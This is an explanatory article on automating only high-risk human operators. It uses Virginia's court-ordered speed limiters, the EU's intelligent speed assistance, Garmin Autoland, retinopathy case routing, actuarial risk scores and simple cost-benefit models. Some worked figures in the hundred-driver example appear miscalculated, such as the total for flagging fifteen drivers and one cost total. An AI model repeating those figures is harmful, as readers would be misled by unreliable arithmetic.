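# Automating by Risk Level: When AI Should Replace Only the Riskiest Human Operators

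## What does it mean to automate by risk level?

Selective automation gives a machine control for some people or some cases, chosen by risk, while other people keep control themselves. Uniform automation applies the same automation to everyone, whatever their risk. The operator is the person who would otherwise be in control, such as a driver, pilot, judge or doctor. For speeding, Virginia and the European Union have made opposite choices between selective and uniform automation, using devices with the same name.

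Virginia's program for automatically limiting drivers' speed applies only to offenders. Since July 1, 2026, courts have been able to order drivers convicted of reckless speeding or racing to install "intelligent speed assistance" in their cars. The Code of Virginia, in *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, defines this as a system that limits a vehicle's speed based on the speed limit where it is driving. In some cases it is an alternative to a suspended license, according to the Virginia DMV's guide, *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

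The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires intelligent speed assistance in new motor vehicles, whatever the buyer's driving record. The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* gives July 2024 as the date from which every new car sold must have it. The European device is also much weaker. Under the regulation, drivers must be able to switch it off and to exceed the speed it prompts. The two policies therefore differ in both whom they cover and how much control they give the device, and comparing their crash figures directly would confuse the effects of these two differences.

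Virginia's device uses satellite positioning to find the posted speed limit and keeps the car from exceeding it. This is hardly AI, but it still counts as automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, applies the term to any device or system that independently performs a function a human used to carry out. Many of the oldest examples of selective automation are similarly simple.

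### Record, state and case

A rule must determine when the machine takes over from the human operator. Discussions of "risky operators" often confuse three such rules, which are based on different factors and fail in different ways.

A record trigger depends on the person's history or skill. In Virginia's program, for example, drivers get the device after a conviction or an accumulation of demerit points. From then on, it caps the car's speed on every trip, including trips when the driver didn't intend to speed.

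A state trigger depends on the operator's condition at the moment, such as whether a driver is drunk or asleep, or a pilot unconscious. Garmin's Autoland, which can land certain small aircraft without human help, has a trigger of this type. It takes over if the pilot stops responding or if the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the air inside has become, passes a safe limit. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports what was apparently Autoland's first use outside testing and certification, on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and Autoland flew it to an airport near Denver. On the way, a computer-generated voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots were conscious. They had put on oxygen masks and chosen to let the system fly. The charter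 company's chief executive said in a statement printed by King Air Magazine that the system had engaged automatically because of the cabin altitude. Cabin altitude is a reasonable sign of incapacitation, since thin air disables people within minutes, but in this case it was misleading. A system of this type will usually have to rely on indirect signs of the operator's condition, and will sometimes produce a false positive, flagging a low-risk operator as high-risk.

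A case trigger depends on the task, not on who the operator is. Case routing means deciding for each case whether the human or the machine handles it. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied it to photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and giving every image to the algorithm reduced it to 4%. Dividing the images between the algorithm and doctors gave the best result, about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images but did far worse than its average on a small set. Automating the easy images also freed more doctors to examine each remaining one. The percentages are specific to a 2019 image classifier, but the reasoning applies to any later system whose errors are unevenly spread.

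Actual policies combine these triggers. Virginia's speed limiter most closely resembles the alcohol interlock, a breath-testing device that keeps a car from starting when the driver has been drinking. ARLnow's *Traffic-safety advocates hail new Va. law targeting 'super-speeders'* makes the same comparison. Drivers get an interlock because of their record, after a drunk-driving charge or conviction, and must then pass a breath test on each trip before the car will start. This is much more precise than a record trigger alone, because a convicted driver who is sober can still drive as normal. European law also requires every new vehicle to have a standard interface that makes an interlock easier to fit, whether or not one is ever installed.

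The same holds for systems that warn of drowsiness or distraction. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) lists advanced distraction warnings among the features required in new cars and vans since July 7, 2026. Every new car and van has the equipment, but it acts only when the driver's attention lapses. Whether that is uniform or selective depends on whether we count installations or interventions. Interventions matter more for this subject, because an idle device doesn't take control from anyone.

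Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a car that would continuously weigh state and case. They give the driver an "involvement deficit" score from 0 (fully able to drive) to 1 (unable to contribute at all). The vehicle gets a similar score for how much of the driving its automation cannot do under present conditions. For a road of fixed difficulty, they add the two deficits and subtract 1. A drowsy driver at 0.7 in a car at 0.5 gives 0.2. Any result above zero means that the driver and car together cannot manage the whole task, so the car should begin a safety stop. Below zero, there is capacity to spare, and what remains is to decide how to share the work. This is a framework, not yet a working system. Halin and colleagues say that the driver's score can only be estimated, and that nobody yet knows how to compute the road's difficulty in a way useful for judging risk.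 The framework does not consider past convictions, so a wide-awake driver with a terrible record scores as well as anybody else.

Automating by a driver's record catches different risks than automating by the driver's current state. A trigger based on the record misses the careful driver who falls asleep once in thirty years, while one based on current state misses the alert driver who likes to go at 110 mph.

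### How much control passes to the machine

Three degrees of control are enough for most purposes. A machine can advise the operator and leave the decision to them, set limits and leave them in charge within those limits, or take over the whole task.

The European speed system mostly advises. The European Commission lists four designs manufacturers may choose from: a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, and a speed control that gently slows the car. The driver can override even the speed control by pressing the pedal a little harder. An override is a human decision that departs from what the machine recommends or does, and when overriding is that easy, the machine's action is in effect advice. Virginia's device sets a limit. The driver still steers, brakes and chooses the speed, but cannot exceed the cap. Autoland takes over. It selects the airport,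 flies there, makes the radio calls, lands and stops the aircraft on the runway.

The degree of automation can vary independently of what triggers it. A drowsiness warning and Autoland both respond to the operator's state, but the warning only alerts the operator, while Autoland flies the aircraft. A policy based on people's records could also only give advice, for example by offering doctors with high error rates a software-generated second opinion that they are free to ignore. A wrongly flagged person loses more when the automation takes more control, so a trigger that is accurate enough for a warning may not be nearly accurate enough for a takeover.

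### Two meanings of "high-risk"

People use "high-risk" to describe both operators and tasks, and draw opposite conclusions about automation. A high-risk operator is someone likely to do harm, which is a reason to automate their work. A high-risk task is one where a mistake would do serious harm, so people usually want to keep a human in charge. The European Union's AI Act uses the term in the second sense when it requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems.

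Few tasks carry higher stakes than firing weapons from an aircraft. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment comparing manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Tracking error was higher under manual control than under either form of automation, but pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommends that pilots keep control of weapons release because of measured performance, not the moral weight of the act. Its argument is therefore narrower than the intuition that a person should make such decisions, and it would no longer hold if a later system performed better without the pilot.

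The two meanings are easier to reconcile with a third quantity. Comparative risk is the harm expected if the human acts minus the harm expected if the machine acts. In the simplest case a mistake does the same damage *D* whoever makes it, the human errs with probability *p*<sub>H</sub> and the machine with probability *p*<sub>M</sub>, so that

comparative risk = *D* × (*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>M</sub>).

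A positive figure favors the machine. Higher stakes make *D* larger, so the choice matters more, but they cannot turn a positive figure into a negative one. Suppose a doctor misreads 6% of scans and a program misreads 4%. The program is the safer reader whether a misreading causes a week's delay or the loss of an eye. By the same reasoning, the fact that a driver is dangerous does not justify automation if the available machine would drive worse.

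High stakes can still be a reason to keep a human if a mistake does more harm when a machine makes it. Raghu and colleagues mention that a machine's mistakes may be harder to notice and correct, and that the people affected may prefer a human decision. They account for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a penalty, λ. Even a heavy penalty does not rule out automation altogether, because on the images where the algorithm makes no errors there is nothing to multiply. On these numbers, someone who strongly prefers human judgment should still hand over a large share of the work. The argument assumes that those images can be identified in advance. It also applies the penalty only to errors, so it leaves out the objection that a machine should not decide at all, even correctly.

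### Where the idea comes from

Comparisons between trained people and fixed rules are much older than AI. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace them to sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. The count was an early risk score, a number that predicts how likely a person or case is to lead to harm. Three prison psychiatrists who also judged the parolees were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

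In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical prediction means weighing the facts in one's head, and statistical prediction means combining them by a fixed rule. Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but later critics corrected it, which meant the rule had done as well or better in every study. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failures. The rule was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap roughly as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the rule did.

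These results are a problem for selective automation, although people often cite them in favor of automation generally. Grove and Meehl looked for areas in which clinicians did better and found none. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference. If that were true everywhere, no group of people or cases would be worth leaving to human judgment. The eye scans support selective automation, because the algorithm had an identifiable weak spot there. Each field has to be checked separately for such a weak spot. Grove and Meehl argue that no expert is entitled to claim to be an exception without keeping a record of hits and misses. A policy of sorting experts by skill would need the same records.

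Grove and Meehl also discuss the best-known argument for overrides. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but the professor has a broken leg and is in a hip cast. The formula should obviously be ignored. Clinicians often say that their own departures from a formula are like this. But if those departures were right more often than wrong, clinicians would beat the formula overall, and they do not. Grove and Meehl concede that this reasoning has a gap, because clinicians also disagree with formulas out of inconsistency, and a few good overrides could be hidden among many careless ones. They knew of no study that had separated the two kinds.

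Even with a perfect forecast, someone must still decide what to do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, distinguish prediction from judgment, which is working out how good or bad each outcome would be. A bank may know the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, but it must still decide how much worse it is to approve a fraud than to refuse an honest customer. Similarly, a risk score can rank drivers from safest to most dangerous, but someone must still decide at what level of risk automation should replace the driver.

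A separate tradition, human-factors engineering, began with the division of labor between people and machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered which parts of air-traffic control each should do. Engineers still refer to the "Fitts list" of what people do better and what machines do better. According to the foreword, some readers were likely to dispute the report's view that people are very poor at monitoring machines and that machines might do the monitoring instead. The dispute continues because partial automation tends to turn the operator into a monitor.

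Such a list fixes in advance which tasks go to the human and which to the machine. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) describes how the field moved on to adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the two from moment to moment. In one version, a classifier, sometimes a neural network, reads signals from the operator's brain, heart and eyes and triggers automated help when it detects overload. This is a state trigger, and researchers were working on the idea by the 1980s. They were usually concerned with competent operators having a difficult moment. The practice of sorting operators into safe and dangerous ones came from insurance, licensing and the courts.

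*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) supplied the vocabulary that much of the field now uses. It divides a task into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets the designer automate each part to a different level. Autoland is highly automated in all four parts. The European speed warning gathers and analyzes information but leaves the choice and the action to the driver. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the human error rate used in a comparison of risk may change once the task is automated. Wickens, writing in the survey by Hancock and colleagues, describes the usual worry that more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators less aware of what is going on and slower to recover when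 it fails, though he adds that this trade-off is far from inevitable. In a 2010 analysis, more automation did not necessarily make recovery worse, and clear displays and training for unexpected failures may be part of the reason.

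## When is selective automation better than automating everyone?

Comparative risk leaves out what it costs to switch from the human to the machine. Somebody has to pay for the equipment, and many people would rather keep control. The choice therefore depends on three quantities, all in the same unit, such as dollars a year:

- *h*, the harm expected if the human stays in control
- *a*, the harm expected if the machine takes over
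- *c*, the cost of automating, including the value the person puts on control

The rule is to automate a person when

*h* − *a* > *c*.

The left side is the comparative risk, and the right side varies between people just as much. Someone who hates commuting may have a negative *c* and would let the car drive even if it were no safer, while someone who loves driving might want thousands of dollars to give it up.

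To compare the two policies, add up what each person costs. Under uniform automation, everyone costs *a* + *c*. Under selective automation, the people whom the machine replaces also cost *a* + *c*, and everyone else costs *h*. The replaced people cost the same under both policies and cancel out, which leaves

uniform total − selective total = the sum of (*a* + *c* − *h*) over everyone who keeps control.

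If the planner follows the rule for every person, no term in this sum is negative, because the planner has already moved anyone with *h* above *a* + *c* to the machine. Selective automation then cannot do worse than uniform automation. But this result assumes that the planner knows each person's *h*, *a* and *c*, and can find them out at no cost. Real policies sort some people wrongly, and the courts, tests or software used to sort them cost money.

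### A hundred drivers

Some invented numbers show how much those mistakes matter. Suppose that 10 out of 100 drivers have 0.20 crashes a year each and the other 90 have 0.03 each. The risky ten have 2.0 crashes a year and the safe ninety have 2.7, for a total of 4.7. Suppose also that a machine that does all the driving has 0.04 crashes a year in any driver's car, and that *c* is zero for now.

Giving the machine to everyone reduces the total to 4.0 crashes a year, while giving it only to the risky ten reduces it to 3.1. The difference of 0.9, which is the sum in the formula, comes from the 90 drivers who each have 0.01 fewer crashes a year than the machine. The machine is safer than the average driver, who has 0.047 crashes a year, but less safe than 90 of the 100 drivers.

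If half of the ten people flagged are false positives, the machine replaces five risky drivers and five safe ones, and the other five risky drivers keep driving. The total is then 3.95 crashes, and the advantage over uniform automation shrinks from 0.9 crashes to 0.05. Nearly all of that loss comes from the risky drivers who weren't flagged, because each of them adds 0.16 crashes, while replacing a safe driver by mistake adds only 0.01.

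Missing a risky driver adds 0.16 crashes on average, while replacing a safe one adds only 0.01, so a planner who cares only about crashes should flag people generously. Flagging 15 drivers, the risky ten and five safe ones, gives 3.15 crashes, almost as good as perfect sorting. If a driver has probability *p* of being risky, replacing that driver prevents crashes on average when 0.16*p* > 0.01(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 1/17, about 6%. A driver about whom the planner knows nothing has a 10% chance of being risky, so a planner with no information should automate everyone. A risk score is then useful for finding people safe enough to exempt.

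### A better machine

Suppose the machine improves to 0.015 crashes a year, half the rate of a safe driver.

| Who gets the machine | Crashes a year, machine at 0.04 | Crashes a year, machine at 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Everyone | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| The ten risky drivers | 3.1 | 2.85 |
| Ten flagged drivers, half of them false positives | 3.95 | 3.7 |

Uniform automation now results in far fewer crashes than selective automation, which gains little from the better machine because only ten people use it. When automation costs nothing, selective automation is better than automating everyone or no one only if the machine's crash rate is between those of the safe and risky drivers.

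The cost of automation can restore the case for selectivity. At $50,000 a crash, replacing a risky driver prevents 0.185 crashes a year, worth $9,250, while replacing a safe driver prevents 0.015, worth $750. If automation costs between those two amounts per person each year, the rule picks only the risky ten. At $2,000, for example, crashes and automation together cost $162,500 a year under selective automation, $235,000 with no automation and $275,000 under uniform automation, even though uniform automation has the fewest crashes. At $500, uniform automation is the cheapest, with a total of $125,000 compared with $147,500 for selective automation.

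Selective automation is better across an $8,500 range of automation costs, which is the difference between what a risky driver's crashes cost each year ($10,000) and what a safe driver's cost ($1,500). A better machine moves this range upward without narrowing it. With the machine's crash rate at 0.04, selective automation was better at any cost up to $8,000, including zero. With a machine that never crashed, it would be better between $1,500 and $10,000. No machine can justify spending more than $1,500 a year to replace a safe driver, because that is all the driver's crashes cost.

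Better machines therefore remove the reason for selective automation only if *c* is also low. Equipment usually gets cheaper with time, but the value people put on control may not fall. Putting a figure on that value, or on the harm from a crash, takes judgment in the sense used by Agrawal and colleagues, whose model accounts separately for the time and effort that judgment requires.

### What belongs in the cost

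Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a similar rule for firms. A firm reduces its costs by moving a task from a person to an AI system exactly when

*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*,

where *C* is the direct cost of using the person, *R* is the risk that comes with that person, and *C*′ and *R*′ are the same quantities for the AI. The factor *λ* converts risk into money. Rearranged, this is *h* − *a* > *c* again, with *c* as the difference between two direct costs. That matters for paid operators. Replacing a private motorist saves no salary, but replacing a truck driver does, so *c* may be well below zero. A firm might then automate even its safest drivers, with a machine that drives slightly worse than they do. Selecting by risk is easier to sustain where the operator is unpaid, or where the machine costs more than the operator.

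In the model, either a human or a machine should do all of a given task, whichever costs less, because costs rise in proportion to the share of the task each does. Splitting a task makes sense only if the costs are equal or an outside rule requires it. A firm with many different tasks may still use both humans and machines, because the risks differ from task to task. The same logic applies to selective automation, where the risks differ from person to person. The all-or-nothing result depends on costs being proportional, and Banerjee and colleagues note that more complicated costs could make a gradual mix optimal.

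Their model also spreads the cost of training an AI over all the places that use it, so the average cost per place falls as use grows. This average can be misleading when choosing between selective and uniform automation. Suppose that developing the better machine costs $60,000 a year and equipping each car costs another $500. Across 100 drivers, the average is $1,100, which is more than the $750 gained by replacing a safe driver. But the $60,000 is the same whether 10 people or 100 use the machine, so only the extra $500 should count, and the safe drivers are worth automating. The development cost matters when deciding whether to automate anyone at all.

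Some drawbacks of automation grow with the share of people who hand over control. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) list four that ordinary calculations miss: the loss of unwritten know-how, AI systems failing together, the expense of bringing people back if regulators later require human oversight, and damage to public trust. They work at a research lab of the bank Santander and focus mainly on jobs in finance, but the second drawback applies directly to cars. A hundred cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same morning, which a hundred human drivers rarely do. If only ten of the cars are automated, a faulty update doesn't affect the other ninety. An expected number of crashes doesn't show this difference because it averages good years with bad ones.

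Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning when automated steps take up at least 80% of a process's working time, unless regulation requires a human somewhere in the process. The protocol's weights came from discussions among the lab's own experts, and the worked examples are stylized job profiles, so there is no reason to think 80% is the right threshold elsewhere. The useful idea is that the last few automations can have greater downsides than the first few.

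Costs and risks also change with time. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, once an AI-only arrangement becomes the cheapest, it remains so if the AI's combined cost and risk never rises, the human's stays fixed and switching costs almost nothing. Selective automation could then be a stage on the way to uniform automation. But these are strong assumptions, because human drivers also get safer as ordinary cars improve, and a machine's costs can also rise. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues project that AI will become more reliable each year while its regulatory exposure grows, and they want firms to re-evaluate even approved automations every quarter.

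### Harm to other people

So far we have counted the harm from a crash as $50,000, whoever suffers it. If drivers bore all of that harm themselves, there would be little need to impose the rule, because a well-informed risky driver would compare $9,250 with *c* and make the same choice. Suppose half the harm falls on other people. Automation is then worth only $4,625 to the driver, so a driver for whom it costs $6,000 will turn it down, even though it would save $3,250 overall. Harm to others therefore gives the state a reason to intervene that it would not have if drivers endangered only themselves.

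It also makes the difference between drivers larger than crash counts suggest, because dangerous driving tends to cause worse crashes. According to NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, speeding was a factor in 28% of fatal crashes in 2024 but only 8% of crashes that damaged only property. Pedestrians are especially vulnerable, and according to NHTSA their risk of death and injury starts to climb steeply at an impact speed of 20 to 25 mph. If a risky driver's average crash cost $100,000 instead of $50,000, replacing that driver with the better machine would be worth $19,250 a year, and the range of costs in which selective automation is better would more than double.

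Third parties also complicate *c*. A street racer may value the freedom to drive at 110 mph at $20,000 a year, and a planner who counted that full value would exempt the most dangerous person on the road. The planner can refuse to count the enjoyment of breaking the law. That is easier to defend for Virginia's speed limiter, which blocks only illegal speeds, than for a machine that takes over all the driving.

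When automation costs $2,000 a person, selective automation is much cheaper overall than uniform automation, but it also leaves 1.35 more crashes a year. Some of the victims will be people, such as pedestrians, who don't benefit from a driver's enjoyment or from the money that drivers save on equipment.

### Many safe people and a few dangerous ones

Public health has an older version of this choice. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two strategies for preventing disease. A high-risk strategy means finding the people most likely to fall ill and treating them. A population strategy means trying to reduce everyone's risk a little, for example by changing what a whole country eats. Selective automation is a high-risk strategy, and uniform automation resembles a population strategy.

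Discussing the high-risk strategy, Rose warned that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. One example was Down's syndrome, which becomes much more likely as the mother gets older. In the figures Rose used, mothers aged 40 and over had about 1% of all births and 13% of the births with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30, each at very low risk, had about half of the births with Down's syndrome. Similarly, the 90 safe drivers cause 2.7 of the 4.7 crashes, or 57%. Replacing only the ten risky drivers would leave those 2.7 crashes, even if the machine were perfect.

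A measure can do a lot for a population while offering little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. If the machine's crash rate is 0.015 a year, automating everyone prevents 1.35 crashes a year among the safe drivers. But each of them avoids only one crash in 67 years, and few people would give up driving for that.

Safe drivers cause most of the crashes in Rose's arithmetic, but a machine may not be able to prevent those crashes, so it doesn't follow that everyone should be replaced. If the machine's crash rate is 0.04, replacing the safe drivers prevents no crashes. Even if its rate is 0.015, replacing the ten risky drivers prevents more crashes (1.85) than replacing the other ninety.

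Rose also recognized that when each person gains little, a small side effect can cancel the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complication rate was only about one in 1,000 a year. Rose was more willing to presume that a measure was safe if it removed a harmful exposure, such as smoking, than if it added something new. He wanted advocates of new interventions to provide evidence of safety. Automation is a new intervention, so by this standard, giving it to safe drivers, who have less to gain, requires stronger evidence.

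Research on speeding uses much the same arithmetic. Doecke, Kloeden and McLean (2011), in *Casualty crash reductions from reducing various levels of speeding*, multiplied the share of cars at each speed on South Australian roads by the relative risk of an injury crash at that speed. They then calculated how much each group of speeders would contribute to the reduction in crashes if all speeders slowed by 1 km/h. On Adelaide's 60 km/h roads, drivers 1 to 5 km/h over the limit accounted for 56% of the reduction and drivers 16 to 20 km/h over for 8%. The mildest speeders accounted for the largest share on seven of the eight types of road. *Is a focus on low level speeding justified?*, a 2010 abstract, reports a similar analysis for New South Wales and describes low-level speeding as a major safety problem because so many drivers do it, even though each poses a much lower risk.

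Doecke and colleagues' comparison assumes that everyone slows by the same amount, but a speed limiter set to 50 km/h slows a driver at 65 km/h by 15 km/h and a driver at 55 km/h by only 5 km/h. Their published risk curve can be used to compare the two interventions on Adelaide's 50 km/h roads, with the same drivers and risks in each case. If everyone slows by 1 km/h, drivers at 55 km/h account for about 1.6 times as many prevented crashes as drivers at 65 km/h. Under a 50 km/h cap, the two groups account for roughly equal numbers, although more than six times as many cars travel at 55 km/h.

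Doecke and colleagues also excluded drivers going more than 20 km/h over the limit, partly because their risk estimates at those speeds came from very few crashes. Their results therefore do not measure the harm done by extreme speeders, the drivers Virginia's program targets.

A program like Virginia's could miss most of the speeding drivers in fatal crashes. NHTSA found that 23% of the speeding drivers in fatal US crashes in 2024 had a speeding conviction from the previous five years, compared with 15% of the other drivers. Fitting a device after every such conviction would therefore have reached at most 23% of the speeding drivers. Virginia's program requires more than an ordinary speeding ticket, so it probably reaches fewer.

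### When the case is hard for the machine too

If the machine has the same crash rate in every car, replacing the riskiest drivers is most useful. A planner can then rank people by their own crash rate, *h*, and needs the machine's crash rate, *a*, only to decide where to stop. This ranking doesn't work when whatever makes a person risky also makes the machine risky.

Suppose that five of the ten risky drivers are reckless, and the other five are careful but live on unplowed mountain roads. The first machine has 0.25 crashes a year on those roads and 0.04 elsewhere. Replacing all ten drivers gives 4.15 crashes a year, and replacing only the reckless five gives 3.9. The mountain drivers crash often, but the machine would crash even more often on their roads. Raghu and colleagues rank eye scans by human error minus machine error for the same reason.

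With partial automation, *a* includes the harm done by whatever the human still controls. A drunk driver with a speed limiter is still drunk, so both *h* and *a* are high. The limiter may help that driver less than it helps a sober one who likes to go fast.

Medicine has a similar dispute over whether to treat the patients at highest risk or those who would benefit most. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) argues for treating those who would benefit most, using data from a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Among patients with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the usual target group, the treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points. Among patients predicted to benefit by a machine-learning model, the reduction was 9.36 points. Some gap was inevitable because the second group was selected for large expected effects, but its size suggests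 that risk can be a poor guide to benefit.

Targeting by risk also has some merit. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) mentions research in which high-risk people had a higher "ceiling" for potential impact. In automation, the ceiling is *h*, because a machine cannot prevent more crashes than the person would have had. A high *h* is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a large benefit.

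Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by estimated benefit, using data from five randomized trials that ranged from grants for poor families in India to acupuncture for headaches. High-risk people benefited more on average in most of the trials, but the benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by benefit worked much better when the model could estimate benefits accurately, even for a policymaker who gave extra weight to helping the worst-off. To get that accuracy, however, they had to let the model see part of the outcomes in advance, because the information actually available in most of the trials was not good enough.

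Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same contrast between benefit and risk. The benefit of full automation is easier to estimate than that of a medical treatment, because when a machine does all the driving, its crash rate depends on the roads and the traffic, and hardly at all on who would otherwise have driven. A company can therefore measure *a* by running the machine on the same kinds of roads, and a planner can separately estimate *h* from people's past driving. This method doesn't work for a speed limiter, because its effect depends on the person who is still driving.

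## How are high-risk people identified, and how accurately?

To decide which people to replace with AI, a planner needs to know each person's *h*, the harm expected if that person stays in control. Nobody can observe *h* directly. An insurer or licensing agency sees only whether someone crashed, and most drivers, including most of the bad ones, don't crash in a given year. Car insurers have the longest experience with this problem, and most of their methods are simple formulas, not AI.

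### Rating factors

Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, begin by sorting people or cases into groups by risk score, a process called risk stratification. They calculate the score from facts called rating factors. Typical rating factors in *Zero-Inflated Tweedie Boosted Trees with CatBoost for Insurance Loss Analytics* (2024) include the driver's age, sex, marital status and credit score, the age and use of the car, where the driver lives, expected mileage and years without a claim. Competition encourages insurers to sort people this way. The textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* explains that an insurer that overcharges a safe group will lose it to a cheaper rival and keep only the costly customers.

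A claim-frequency model turns these factors into an expected number of claims a year. The standard model is a Poisson regression, in which each factor multiplies the rate. For example, with invented numbers, a base rate of 0.05 claims a year becomes 0.06 for a young driver (×1.5) with a rural address (×0.8).

Researchers often test accident-prediction models on about 678,000 French car insurance policies. According to *The Credibility Transformer* (2024), the drivers average one accident every 13.6 years. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) fitted a Poisson regression to the data, and the predicted rates ranged from one accident in 40 years to more than one a year.

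That range makes drivers look easier to tell apart than they are. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) compared several models with the simplest alternative, giving every driver the same rate. On policies held back for testing, the regression reduced the prediction error by about 4%, and a neural network reduced it only slightly more, by about 5%. Chance accounts for most of the remaining error, so no model could get close to zero.

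### Updating from a driver's own record

Experience rating updates a person's premium from their own record. Schiegl (2010), in *About the Justification of Experience Rating*, describes the classic European method. It assumes that each driver has an underlying crash rate, and that these rates vary between drivers according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Two numbers define the curve, a shape *α* and a rate *β*, and its mean is *α*/*β*. After *n* years and *k* crashes, a driver's expected crash rate is

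(*α* + *k*) / (*β* + *n*).

Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 20, so the average driver has 0.05 crashes a year. After three years, a driver with two crashes has an expected rate of 3/23, or 0.130 crashes a year, and a driver with none has 1/23, or 0.043. The formula adds one imaginary crash and 20 imaginary years of driving to each driver's actual record.

Two crashes in three years is 0.667 a year, five times the estimate for that driver. The estimate is so much lower because, with these numbers, fewer than two drivers in a million have a true rate of 0.667 or more, while about 35% have rates between 0.05 and 0.20. Some of that 35% will crash twice in three years through bad luck, and they far outnumber the drivers whose true rate is 0.667 or more.

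The same estimate is also a weighted average of the driver's own record and the population average. The driver's record gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + *β*), which actuaries call credibility. Here that weight is 3/23, or 13%, and the population average gets the other 87%. This driver's record would count for half after 20 years.

*An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors* (Gebers, 2003) followed 184,836 licensed drivers through two three-year periods in the 1990s.

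| Crashes in 1993–95 | Share of drivers | Crashes a year per driver, 1996–98 | Rate predicted by the formula | Share of all crashes, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 0.047 | 0.043 | 80% |
| One | 11.9% | 0.070 | 0.087 | 17% |
| Two | 1.4% | 0.099 | 0.130 | 3% |
| Three or more | 0.2% | 0.152 | 0.174 or more | 0.5% |

Even the formula's cautious estimate for the two-crash driver was too high, although the invented curve fits the first period very well. It predicts that 87.0% of drivers will have no crashes in three years and 11.3% will have one, close to the actual shares. Venter warns in *Effects of Variations from Gamma-Poisson Assumptions* that two curves can predict nearly the same crash counts and still imply quite different premiums. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.9 and a rate of 38 has the same mean as the invented curve and fits the counts about as well. But it predicts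 later rates of 0.046, 0.071 and 0.095 for drivers with no crashes, one and two, which are almost exactly right. An actuary has to follow the same people into a second period to tell which curve is better.

Venter also reports older data in which three claim-free years gave drivers a credibility of only 6% to 10%, compared with 13% in the worked example. The second and third years added less than the formula implied. Venter attributes this to changes in people's risk over time, which make old records less informative.

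### Calibration and false positives

A risk score is calibrated if its predictions are right on average, so that drivers with a predicted rate of 0.10 average 0.10 crashes a year. Calibration isn't enough for selective automation, because predicting 0.05 for every driver in California would be well calibrated but wouldn't help decide which drivers to replace.

The share of correct labels can be even more misleading when crashes are rare. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) uses 100,000 synthetic policies modeled on a Canadian insurer's, and 95.7% of the drivers have no claim. A program that labeled every driver claim-free would be right 95.7% of the time but would identify none of the drivers with claims.

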